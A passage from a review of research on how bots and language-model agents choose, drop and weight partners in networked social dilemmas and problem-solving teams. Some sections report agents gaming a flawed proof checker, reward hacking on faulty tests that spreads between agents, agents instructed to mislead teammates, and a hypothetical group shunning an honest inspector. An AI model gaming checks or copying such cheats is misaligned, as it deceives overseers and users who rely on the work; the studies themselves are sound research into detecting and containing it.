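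Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, studied bots that don't change any links. They placed them at random in a fixed network whose other members copy higher earners. Bots that respond as in Tit-for-Tat favour cooperation once their share of the network exceeds

(kc/b − 1) / (k − 1),

where k is the number of neighbours, c the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to each partner. This may help explain why Tit-for-Tat bots failed in the 2020 experiment. With b = 2c and about 5.4 neighbours, the required share is about 39 percent, but bots made up only about 18 percent of a person's neighbours at the start. (The comparison is rough, because people don't simply copy higher earners and some of their links could change.)

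Even bots that give nothing to anyone can help cooperation in this model, because they fill places beside cooperators that defectors would otherwise take. Too many bots also keep cooperators apart from each other, so an intermediate share works best. But more cooperation does not always mean higher earnings. In the model in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024), adding bots maintained cooperation while total payoffs fell.

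A planner can also leave the links alone and change what agents receive through them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates neighbours who contribute to shared pools and a planner that divides the proceeds. Cooperation fell almost to zero when the planner divided them equally. When shares were proportional to contributions, cooperation stayed at about 50 percent, with high inequality. A trained planner raised it to nearly 100 percent with much less inequality.

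Proportional shares work rather like exclusion, since defectors receive nothing but still have to spend resources to maintain their links. An agent with d neighbours needs at least d + 1 resource units to cooperate, so a defector that has become too poor can't cooperate even if it would now choose to. The rules that Oin and colleagues derived from the planner's behaviour therefore protect agents at the edge of the network from poverty, reward contributions by agents with a moderate number of links, and redistribute resources away from the hubs.

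## Language model agents that choose their neighbours

Language models have been trained on much human writing about trust and betrayal, so they can play a game from a description, without the long training that simulated learners need. In each round, software writes a prompt with the rules, the agent's budget and its neighbours' latest moves, and the model replies whether it will cooperate. A second prompt gives the last move of one neighbour or stranger, and the model chooses whether to keep, drop or add a link to that agent. The software then updates the network for the next round.

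The model doesn't change during the game, so the prompt is its only source of information about its partners. If the prompt includes only the last move, an agent can follow Out-for-Tat, but it has no record from which to estimate trust.

### Eight agents on a changing network

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had groups of eight agents play 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00. To cooperate, it paid 5 cents per neighbour and each neighbour received 10 cents, the same payoffs that McKee and colleagues used with people. An agent that couldn't afford this had to defect. After each round, the software picked either one of the agent's neighbours or one agent it had no link to, and the agent decided whether to cut the existing link or form a new one.

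The agents ran on four small, freely available models, all much weaker than today's leading ones. Each group had eight agents, either all running on the same model or, in mixed groups, two on each model. Each group started in a small-world network (tight clusters with a few shortcuts), a network with hubs, or a random network. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | Mixed groups: small-world / hubs / random | Single-model groups: small-world / hubs / random |
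|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Llama3 | 97% / 97% / 87% | 100% / 100% / 86% |
| Gemma3 | 44% / 53% / 81% | 19% / 47% / 76% |
| Phi3 | 28% / 31% / 37% | 32% / 40% / 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation in random networks to their structure. But in the mixed groups, the random networks also started with the fewest links, 2.5 per agent compared with 6.25 in the small-world networks. Cooperating in the first round therefore cost an agent about 13 cents instead of 31, which might explain the difference just as well.

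In the single-model groups, agents running on Mistral or Llama3 tended to gain links, while less cooperative groups, such as those running on Gemma3, lost some. This fits the idea that agents cut links with defectors, but Fardnia and colleagues report only network-wide averages, not how many links the defectors had or whether any agent became isolated.

The average link counts limit how much isolation could have occurred. Eight agents can have at most 28 links, and the mixed groups that started from a small-world network settled at 6.5 links per agent, or 26 in total. Isolating a single agent would remove seven links, but on average only two were missing. Phi3 defected in 72 percent of its moves in these groups, so most of its partners must have kept it or soon taken it back. The mixed groups that started from a random network went from 10 links to 20. That leaves enough missing links to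 isolate one agent, but these groups also added ten more links than they dropped.

The cooperative models would have earned more by dropping Phi3, even without finding a replacement. An agent that always cooperates loses an average of 2.2 cents per round on a link to a partner that cooperates 28 percent of the time, while the partner earns 8.6 cents. Two agents that always cooperate earn 5 cents each.

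### Whether the option to leave made a difference

Agents could change their links in every condition, so the experiment can't show that being able to do so caused the cooperation. Mistral hardly ever defected, even in groups where Phi3 and Gemma3 often did, and it would probably have cooperated on a fixed network too. In all-Mistral groups, no agent defected, so there were no defectors to exclude.

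Some language models cooperate at much the same rate whether or not they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with shuffled ones. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with shuffled ones. Qwen always cooperated in both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Shuffling removes much of the reason to keep a partner's goodwill, so a model that still cooperates is unlikely to be doing so to avoid losing its partner.

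More recent models can be just as unresponsive. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, play in fixed groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund held less than 120 at the end, all players lost their savings with a known probability. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only reduce their savings. The researchers also placed each model among five scripted players that never contributed, which put the target out of reach. None consistently responded by contributing nothing.

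Several models nevertheless answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked them which of two strategies would earn more, but they still didn't choose it. The threat of exclusion might not deter such an agent, even if it understood that defection would lose it partners. The agent might also keep contributing to a group that exploits it. The experiment didn't let agents leave, so it doesn't show whether they would be equally rigid in choosing partners.

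### How much depends on the wording

Fardnia and colleagues gave the agents three versions of the instructions. With neutral wording, the agents cooperated 65 percent of the time. Cooperation rose to 93 percent when the prompts told them to maximise society's wealth, and to 89 percent when the prompts told them to maximise their own. Both increases are much larger than the difference between starting networks, across which cooperation ranged from 66 to 76 percent in the mixed groups.

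Surprisingly, a selfish goal made agents more cooperative. They may have worked out that cooperation attracts and keeps partners, in which case partner choice was deterring them from defecting. Or they may have associated "wealth" with cooperation without considering their links. Running the same three prompts on a fixed network would help separate these explanations, because selfish agents that cooperate only to attract and keep partners should defect more when links cannot change.

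In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, a selfish goal had the opposite effect. Most models contributed less at zero risk when the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, whereas replacing phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones made little difference. Both effects of a selfish goal could occur if the models were following their incentives, since cooperating on a changing network can benefit the agent, while contributing at zero risk can't. They could also occur if the models reacted unpredictably to small changes in wording.

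The neutral instructions that Fardnia and colleagues used weren't entirely neutral either. They told agents to base their later moves on their neighbours' previous choices, and their decisions about a link on the other agent's previous action. An agent that drops a defector after reading this is partly following the researchers' suggestion. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a way to check for such effects. It varies the agent's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the agent's memory in an otherwise unchanged ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 simulations for each version. A study of partner choice could vary the prompts about links in the same way.

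### Reputation without a choice of partner

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting six models to cooperate in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Agents never chose their partners. In one condition, they kept playing with the same partners. In another, the software gave them random new partners every round and showed them how these partners had behaved.

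The researchers scored each condition on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The score was 7 for single games and 59 for repeated games with the same partners, but only 32 for games with new partners and visible reputations. When agents also learned how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the score fell to 23, although this information could have helped them tell exploitation from justified retaliation.

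In the games with reputations, agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history yet. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. So they punished a bad record but didn't reward a good one. If they chose partners in the same way, a cooperator would gain little from its reputation, but agents couldn't choose partners in these games, so the results don't establish this. Corten and colleagues found a similarly weak effect of reputation among people who couldn't leave their partners.

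Two other arrangements worked better than repetition or reputation. Agents scored 70 when they could let a trusted mediator play for them, and 80 when they could agree on payments that depended on each other's moves. The five-agent example had no such payments.

### Replicating a human network experiment

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language model agents. They placed 625 agents on a grid with four neighbours each, or 604 agents on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours. The agents did not choose their neighbours: the links either stayed fixed or changed at random every round, following the sequence from the original experiment.

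The researchers chose from nine models the one whose average cooperation on the grid was closest to people's. With fixed links, people cooperated 37 percent of the time on the grid and 41 percent on the uneven network, compared with 29 and 31 percent for the agents. When the links kept changing, people cooperated less on both networks, while the agents cooperated less on the grid but more on the uneven network.

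The agents' cooperation rates also varied less than people's. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation of individual rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents, which makes the variance about six times as large among people. The agents also varied much less on both changing networks, but only slightly less on the fixed uneven one. In the policy-gradient model described earlier, the benefit of cooperating to get a better partner is proportional to the variance in cooperation rates. If that also holds for language models, partner choice would give a population of near-identical agents little reason to cooperate. A population that mixes different models might benefit more from partner choice, as long as its agents leave less cooperative partners.

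### Links that change without a decision

*From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents SOCASIM, a simulation whose network changes over time, but it doesn't describe the agents as choosing their links. In each round, some agents propose a joint activity, their neighbours accept or refuse, and those who accepted then decide privately whether to keep their promise. The simulation strengthens or weakens ties according to how often and how well agents interact. An agent can affect its links through its behaviour, much as in the mean-field model by Russell, Nugent and Bara, but it can't decide to drop a particular neighbour.

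In a 25-round simulation with 20 agents, Ling and colleagues found that the share of possible ties that existed rose from 16 to 34 percent and the cooperation rate rose to about 80 percent. They report a correlation of 0.99 between the two and conclude that ties and cooperation reinforce each other. But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same rounds would be highly correlated, and the simulation's rules already make good interactions strengthen ties. The researchers would have to hold ties fixed in some runs to measure their effect.

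*Learning to Make Friends* (2025) describes 30 language model agents that start with no links and form ties through public and private exchanges. Their networks came to resemble real social networks on several statistical measures. The agents faced no social dilemma, so they had no exploiters to avoid.

At the other extreme, agents may be unable to identify anyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies as computer code for groups of up to 256 players. Each strategy could use the number of players who had cooperated, but not their identities. When the researchers simulated users who copied the more successful strategies, selfish strategies came to dominate in the larger groups and total payoffs were low. Agents in such a group can't exclude defectors because they can't identify them. No condition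 let agents identify each other, so the simulations don't show whether identification would have prevented this outcome.

### Voting by label

Agents that can identify one another may exclude peers for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents repeatedly voted to remove one of their members, and each removal required about two-thirds of the votes. The whole group succeeded if it shrank to a set size in time. No agent lost anything by being removed, and none had done anything to deserve it.

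The agents ran on models from three to five families. In some groups, labels showed the agents which family each agent belonged to. In others, the researchers shuffled the labels, replaced them with colours or left them out. After each vote, every agent sent its choice and a short message to two others. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to follow each other's votes and measured how closely these clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 meant no relation, and 1 meant a perfect match.

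The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without labels, from 0.55 to 0.76 with true family names, and from 0.55 to 0.69 with shuffled names. Colours produced similar or higher scores. This means the agents were forming voting blocs around whatever label they saw rather than real similarities between models. The labels also made agreement harder, and groups of 12 succeeded only 61 percent as often with family names as without them.

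The study shows which agents voted together but not whom they removed, and the agents had to remove someone to succeed. It therefore doesn't show that agents would drop a reliable partner because of its label when they could keep everyone. But it points to a risk in any system that pools judgments about whom to exclude, because agreeing votes may reflect a shared label instead of independent evidence. Hiding the model family names removed the voting blocs. Agents could still tell which individual had sent each message, so they could track a partner's past behaviour without knowing its model.

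### Objectors who could not exclude anyone

In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, many agents recognised misconduct but had no way to act on it. Kumari (2026) reported in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents could write to each other, post on a public board and read accepted proofs in a shared library. An automatic checker decided which proofs to accept, and the first accepted proof closed a problem to all other agents.

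The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them discovered a way to get worthless proofs past the checker. Others learned the method from the library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes they had used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. About 9 percent of the agents exploited the flaw from the start, and another 5 percent joined them after following the rules at first. About 24 percent objected, and 62 percent never learned of the exploit.

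The objectors warned others, filed reports and suggested repairs to the checker. Some argued that the cheaters should lose their credit. But according to Kumari, the objectors couldn't block another agent, remove a false proof, reopen a problem or impose a penalty, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time. One objector stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the system, and another left the simulation.

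Leaving let the objectors avoid taking part, but it didn't hurt the cheaters. It may have helped them, since it left fewer competitors for the remaining problems. Cutting individual links might not have been enough either. An exploiter in the prisoner's dilemma needs a partner to exploit, whereas these agents got their credit from the checker. Cutting them off from messages and the library could have slowed the spread of the method, but an agent that already knew it could still have claimed problems. Only someone with authority over the checker or the credit could have prevented that.

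### Bad behaviour that spreads along links

When an agent cuts a link also matters, because its neighbour's misconduct may be copied the first time it is seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest work of six assigned neighbours and couldn't drop any of them. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others never did.

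When the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Isolating the planted cheater wouldn't have stopped all the early cheating, although this pattern makes cutting links to cheaters look like an effective way to contain it. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the agents that were free to choose, so some of the early cheating must have started elsewhere.

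Out-for-Tat would also act too late for some agents, because it cuts a link only after a bad move, and by then they have seen how to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that meets a defector once loses a few points, but here it can become a defector itself. Even a visible rejection offered limited protection. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat too.

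Warnings worked better, and when the honest planted agents pointed out the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30 percent. Agents' tendency to copy cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The network results come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so they may not apply to a population that includes agents more resistant to copying.

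### How exclusion could enforce a harmful norm

An agent that leaves unreliable partners has to decide what counts as reliable. If it judges partners by what it gains from them, it can mistake honest agents for unreliable ones. Suppose four agents approve each other's faulty work, and each earns 3 per round from each of the other three. A fifth agent checks their work properly, which reduces each one's payoff by 1 per round. The four are in the same situation as in the five-agent example, with an honest inspector in place of the defector. Each gains 1 per round by cutting its link to the inspector, so all four do so without needing to coordinate.

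This is inferred from the models, not observed in these experiments. In the games, "cooperation" means only that agents benefit their partners, whatever the effect on anyone else, such as the users who rely on the faulty work. Measures of protection and sorting would both improve after the inspector was removed, because the remaining agents would all be cooperating with each other.

The same deterrence condition applies to an agent that objects. Suppose an agent values speaking up once at 2, and exclusion would lower its payoff by 3 in every later round. It will keep quiet if it weights the next round at least 0.4 times as much as the current one, the same threshold as for an exploiter with a temptation of 2. Shared records could make this worse if agents passed on the objector's reputation as a difficult partner. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's example of a burdensome custom leads to the same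 conclusion.

Their players also expel members that refuse to expel others. Language model agents can follow a similar rule when researchers assign it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents instructed to penalise both defectors and agents that failed to punish defectors did so reliably. The rule supported cooperation, though the agents imposed penalties instead of cutting links. But such a rule could also enforce bad behaviour.

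Vaid's experiments support one step of the argument, that a group of agents can come to treat misconduct as normal. When a shared record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as accepted also made objections less effective. After the same warning from an honest agent, 82 percent cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record didn't label it. The agents ignored the objector, but they had no opportunity to shun it.

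An experiment could test the missing step by letting agents drop neighbours who had objected. If agents dropped objectors more often when the record showed cheating being accepted than when it showed cheating being rejected, they would be using exclusion to defend the misconduct. The researchers would also need planted agents that sent harmless messages as long as the objections, because agents might drop any neighbour that distracts them.

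How much an objector would lose depends on how many others share its view. In the DeepMind study, about 24 agents objected and 14 cheated. If all the cheaters had been able to cut off all the objectors, each objector would still have had 85 of its 99 possible partners. In one of Vaid's networks, a lone objector whose six neighbours all cheated could have lost every link. It could still warn others if it could report problems without going through its neighbours and someone outside the group was reading the reports.

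## Removing unreliable agents from teams that solve tasks together

Language model agents also work in teams, where several agents may answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Links here carry messages instead of payoffs, and they can run in one direction, so one agent can stop reading another's messages without the other doing the same. The agents share a task and gain nothing by exploiting each other. An agent is untrustworthy if its messages lead others to wrong answers, perhaps because it is incompetent or because someone has told it to mislead them.

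Cutting an unreliable agent's links protects the team's answer. It doesn't necessarily deter or reform the agent, which gains nothing from being heard and may have no information about who reads its messages.

A single misleading message can make a model much less accurate. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly by itself, but only 37.3 percent after reading one such message.

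### An early method: blocking by peers

The idea of excluding troublemakers from a network of software agents is older than language models. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) lets agents ostracise peers that break the group's norms. In *Friends No More*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, some agents act as enforcers, which refuse to deal with a violator and block it from reaching their neighbours. The threat of losing the gains from those interactions can deter violations.

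Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues found that violations fell with more enforcers and with stricter ones, and that the shape of the network also mattered. In the *Friends No More* simulations, blocking could not always exclude a violator completely, but it still greatly reduced the number of victims.

The network's shape likely matters partly because a violator can go around a block. A single block isolates a violator that can reach the rest of the network only through one enforcer, but it achieves much less if the violator has a second route through an agent that doesn't enforce the norm.

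Three methods from 2026 apply a similar idea to teams of language models, but software that manages the whole team decides which agents to exclude. The exclusion is therefore not emergent in the sense used so far.

### Scoring each message

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, present a method called DySCo. Before each round of discussion, it scores every message that one agent could send to another. With the default settings, the score is

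0.30 × trust + 0.20 × confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.10 × cost.

Trust is a running estimate of the sender's reliability, and confidence is how sure the sender claims to be. On multiple-choice questions, disagreement is 1 if the two agents' answers differ and 0 if they match. Relevance depends on how useful the sender's role is to the receiver, and cost depends on the message's length. Each agent reads only the k messages with the highest scores. At the end, the agents vote, and each agent's vote is weighted by the trust in that agent times its confidence.

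Disagreement raises the score because an agent learns little from a message that repeats its own answer. But this makes DySCo a weak rule for excluding agents. If two senders differ only in trust and in whether they agree with the receiver, the one that agrees gets the higher score only if its trust is at least 0.83 higher. An agent will therefore often read messages from dissenters it has little reason to trust. To limit the risk, receivers treat messages from low-trust senders as objections to check, not as direct evidence.

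After each round, DySCo moves an agent's trust towards a mixture of a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and the agent's agreement with the majority. If the two count equally and the verifier makes no mistakes, trust moves towards 0.5 both for an agent that is right when the majority is wrong and for one that repeats the majority's mistake.

Gou and Liu tested teams of six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. The teams answered 300 questions of each type, with up to three rounds of discussion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows how many thousands of tokens (word fragments) the models processed per maths question.

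| Method | Maths | Logic | Common sense | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.3 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 0.4 |
| Six separate answers combined | 78.5 | 72.4 | 80.2 | 2.5 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 82.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 14.8 |
| Each reads two random agents | 80.5 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 4.2 |
| Each reads two agents chosen by trust alone | 81.8 | 75.6 | 83.1 | 4.2 |
| DySCo, each reads two agents | 84.3 | 78.5 | 85.4 | 4.5 |

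Choosing senders by trust alone scored only about one point higher than choosing them at random, and the full method added another two or three. All the agents ran on the same model and none was deliberately unreliable. The experiment therefore supports selective reading as a way to use less text and correct honest mistakes, but it doesn't test how well DySCo would contain an agent that misleads the others.

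### Learning which links to use

TodyComm replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. In each round, the network receives every agent's answers and explanations so far, along with measures of how much each agent agrees with those it has heard from and how far it has moved from its own first answer. The network then gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 for how useful a link to that agent would be.

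TodyComm first leaves out agents whose scores are well below the team's average. It then goes through the possible links between the remaining agents, starting with the pair whose scores have the highest product, and adds each link unless it would create a loop or exceed a limit on links per agent. After the last round, the scores also determine how much each agent's vote counts. The network learns by policy gradient, and its reward depends on whether the team's final answer is right, so nobody has to label the unreliable agents.

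Fan and colleagues tested this on teams of six agents over four rounds. Two, three or four agents started giving misleading answers in the third or fourth round. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across five sets of questions. AgentPrune, a comparison method, also learns which links to keep, but it doesn't adapt them to the agents' behaviour after training.

| Method | Two unreliable | Three unreliable | Four unreliable |
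|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 70.9 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| AgentPrune | 77.0 | 60.5 | 55.8 |
| TodyComm | 79.0 | 77.5 | 73.4 |

TodyComm's advantage is large when at least half of the team is unreliable. With two unreliable agents, the advantage is small, and on medical questions TodyComm scored 61.0 percent, below AgentPrune's 66.7 percent.

One ordinary agent working alone averages 79.5 percent on the same five sets, which is higher than any figure in the table. TodyComm recovered most of the performance lost to the unreliable agents, but the team would have done as well or better by asking a single reliable member. Finding one would have been easy in these tests, because all six agents were still reliable in the first round.

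The reliable start probably also helped the network detect the agents that changed. When Fan and colleagues removed the information about how far each agent had moved from its first answer, accuracy on MMLU with four unreliable agents fell from 64.7 to 53.3 percent. An agent that misleads the team from the beginning would not show this shift.

### When the system knows whom to trust

Another version of TodyComm had perfect information about which agents were reliable but did not learn how to link them. It performed surprisingly poorly on MMLU.

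| Version | Two unreliable | Three unreliable | Four unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents known, links not learned | 62.1 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Full TodyComm | 72.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 |

An ordinary agent gets 70.6 percent on this test, so even a team with four known reliable members did worse than one of them alone. Fan and colleagues explain the lowest figure by the fact that four unreliable agents leave only two reliable ones. The two are both right at once about 49.8 percent of the time (0.706 × 0.706), and the team chooses at random when they disagree.

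This explanation doesn't work. If the two agents' mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is right on another 41.5 percent of the questions. Choosing between their answers at random would be correct in half of those cases, which adds 20.8 points and brings the total back to 70.6 percent. Ties between two agents also can't explain the low scores with three or four reliable agents.

Something else must have lowered the scores. The unreliable agents may still have influenced the others or the final vote, or the system may have counted disagreements as errors. The first possibility would fit the decline in scores as the number of unreliable agents rises. In either case, a list of trustworthy agents protects a team only if the rest of the system uses it properly when passing on messages and combining answers.

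Fewer links helped when most of the team was unreliable. With four unreliable agents, limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link raised the full method's accuracy on MMLU from 64.7 to 70.6 percent, the same accuracy as one agent working alone.

### Lowering an agent's weight or cutting it off

A team can also keep an unreliable agent's links but give its messages less weight, as in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. The paper analyses discussions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence each other. In this model, each agent's next opinion combines its first opinion, its current opinion and its peers' opinions. The model accounts for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the beliefs reported over ten rounds by agents built on six language models.

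Suppose that one agent never changes its mind and that everyone reads everyone. In the long run, the share of the other agents' opinions that comes from this agent is

share = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)),

where w is the weight they give its messages and ψ measures how much their final opinions depend on their peers instead of their own first opinions. In a team of six that weights all peers equally, w is 0.2. If ψ is 0.8, the stubborn agent accounts for 0.16/0.36, or 44 percent, of what the others end up believing. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

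| Change | Stubborn agent's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 44% |
| Eight agents instead of six | 36% |
| Half the weight on its messages | 29% |
| Others less open to peers (ψ = 0.5) | 17% |
| Its links cut | 0% |

Halving the agent's weight removes only about a third of its influence, because the other agents also pass on what they have already accepted from it. If they are fully willing to give up their first opinions (ψ = 1), its share is 100 percent for any weight above zero, so only a complete cut protects them in the long run. In a short discussion, a low weight can still be enough. If these agents adopt the weighted average of their peers' opinions in each round, a weight of 0.01 gives the stubborn agent a share of about 10 percent after ten rounds, compared with 89 percent for a weight of 0.2.

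The paper also tests trust weights in actual discussions. The team's owner first gives each agent ten questions with known answers, then squares its accuracy to get its trust weight. Squaring widens the gap between good and bad agents, so 80 percent accuracy gives a weight of 0.64 and 50 percent gives 0.25. During the main task, every message shows its sender's trust weight, which the receiving agent is instructed to treat as its main guide.

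Each team had one unreliable agent and answered common-sense questions and questions about which software tool suits a request. The tests measured how often reliable agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the team answered correctly when it had no unreliable member. The figures below are averages across five language models.

| Trust weights | Unreliable throughout | Unreliable only after the warm-up |
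|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | Not tested |
| Set in the warm-up, then fixed | 7% | 73% |
| No warm-up, updated on a random fifth of questions | 12% | Not tested |
| Set in the warm-up, then updated on a random fifth | Not tested | 22% |

Fixed weights worked well while the agent's behaviour stayed the same, but were much worse than no weights once it changed. An agent that answers all ten warm-up questions correctly gets a weight of 1, compared with 0.64 for an honest peer with 80 percent accuracy, and everyone is then prompted to favour the wrong agent. Continuing to update the weights removed most of this harm, though three of the five models still did worse than without trust weights.

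The other two changes in the model also generally helped in the experiments. One was prompting reliable agents to be more stubborn and persuasive, which made them harder to mislead, although it did little for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model. The other was increasing the team from four agents to eight. However, stubborn agents also resist good arguments, and larger teams need more computing. The paper tested trust weights with only one combination of personality traits, so its results don't establish which of the three approaches is best.

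Weighting an agent's messages also depends on the reader following instructions, whereas cutting the link removes the messages. There is less need here to keep the link so that an agent can earn back trust, because the owner can keep testing a disconnected agent and reconnect it if its answers improve.

### Who decides whom to trust

In the trust experiment, the owner decides how much each agent's messages count, and the agents can't see or change the underlying records. Every reader gets the same trust weight for a given sender, so one mistake by the owner affects the whole team, while a peer that misjudges another agent affects only its own link. But the owner knows the right answers to the test questions, whereas TodyComm requires right answers only during training.

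Peers usually have to judge each other without that information. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* cites work by Buyl and colleagues (2025) in which language models infer each other's reliability and form trust through interaction. But an agent that doesn't know the answer may judge peers by whether they agree with it or with the majority. If four of six agents give the same wrong answer, an agent that trusts the majority will suspect the two reliable ones. DySCo has the same weakness to the extent that it bases trust on agreement with the majority, though its verifier can correct for this.

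Peers in a team could use the basic trust estimate from the five-agent example if they learned the right answer after each task. They would count correct and incorrect answers instead of cooperations and defections. If nobody learns the right answer, the peers' trust estimates can only be as good as their own judgement.

### What a team can lose by excluding an agent

A short test can lead a team to exclude a reliable agent, just as misread moves can in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of answering six or fewer of ten questions correctly. Its trust weight would then be 0.36 or less, and the team would largely ignore it.

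Fan and colleagues argue that leaving out a useful agent is more dangerous than letting in a bad one. A bad agent that passes the first selection still has to compete for links, and a limit on links restricts how many others it can reach. If TodyComm leaves out a useful agent, no later choice of links in that round can recover its information, so the method excludes only agents that score well below the average. But this also makes exclusion depend on an agent's teammates. An agent that scores 0.6 might lose its links in a team where everyone else scores 0.9, but it would be the best member of a team where the others score 0.5.

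A single trust weight can also hide what an agent is good at. Suppose a specialist is right on 95 percent of maths questions and 50 percent of medical ones, while a generalist is right on 75 percent of both. If the warm-up contains equal numbers of maths and medical questions, the specialist's expected accuracy is 72.5 percent. Squaring each agent's accuracy gives the specialist a weight of about 0.53 and the generalist 0.56, so the team would prefer the generalist even on maths. With a separate weight for maths, the specialist would get about 0.90 and the generalist would stay at 0.56. The owner would need more test questions to estimate separate weights, and would have to know in advance which kinds of task to separate.

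DySCo partly allows for this through its relevance term, without which accuracy on maths questions fell by 1.1 points. TodyComm still worked when Fan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. After training on science questions, for example, it reached 63.4 percent on MMLU with four unreliable agents, close to the 64.7 percent it reached after training on MMLU itself. But the unreliable agents in these tests tried to mislead on every subject, so the result doesn't show whether the method can detect an agent that is reliable on only some subjects.

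Cutting links can also split a team into groups that no longer exchange messages. If each of six agents reads only two others, they can form two closed groups of three, and neither group would learn of an error the other had noticed. DySCo's preference for disagreement counters this as long as the groups have different answers. Gou and Liu still recommend occasionally adding random links between groups. They also warn that agents who happen to be right early on may attract most of the attention, leaving minority views unheard. Occasional links to less trusted agents would reduce that risk but would also let some misleading messages through.

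Removing an unreliable agent is most likely to split a team when that agent connects the others. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested some teams in which a hub exchanged messages with every other agent, while the others could communicate only through it. An unreliable hub misled reliable agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for an unreliable agent at the edge and 33 percent in teams where everyone was linked. Cutting off the hub would stop this but leave the remaining agents working alone unless the team could create new links between them.
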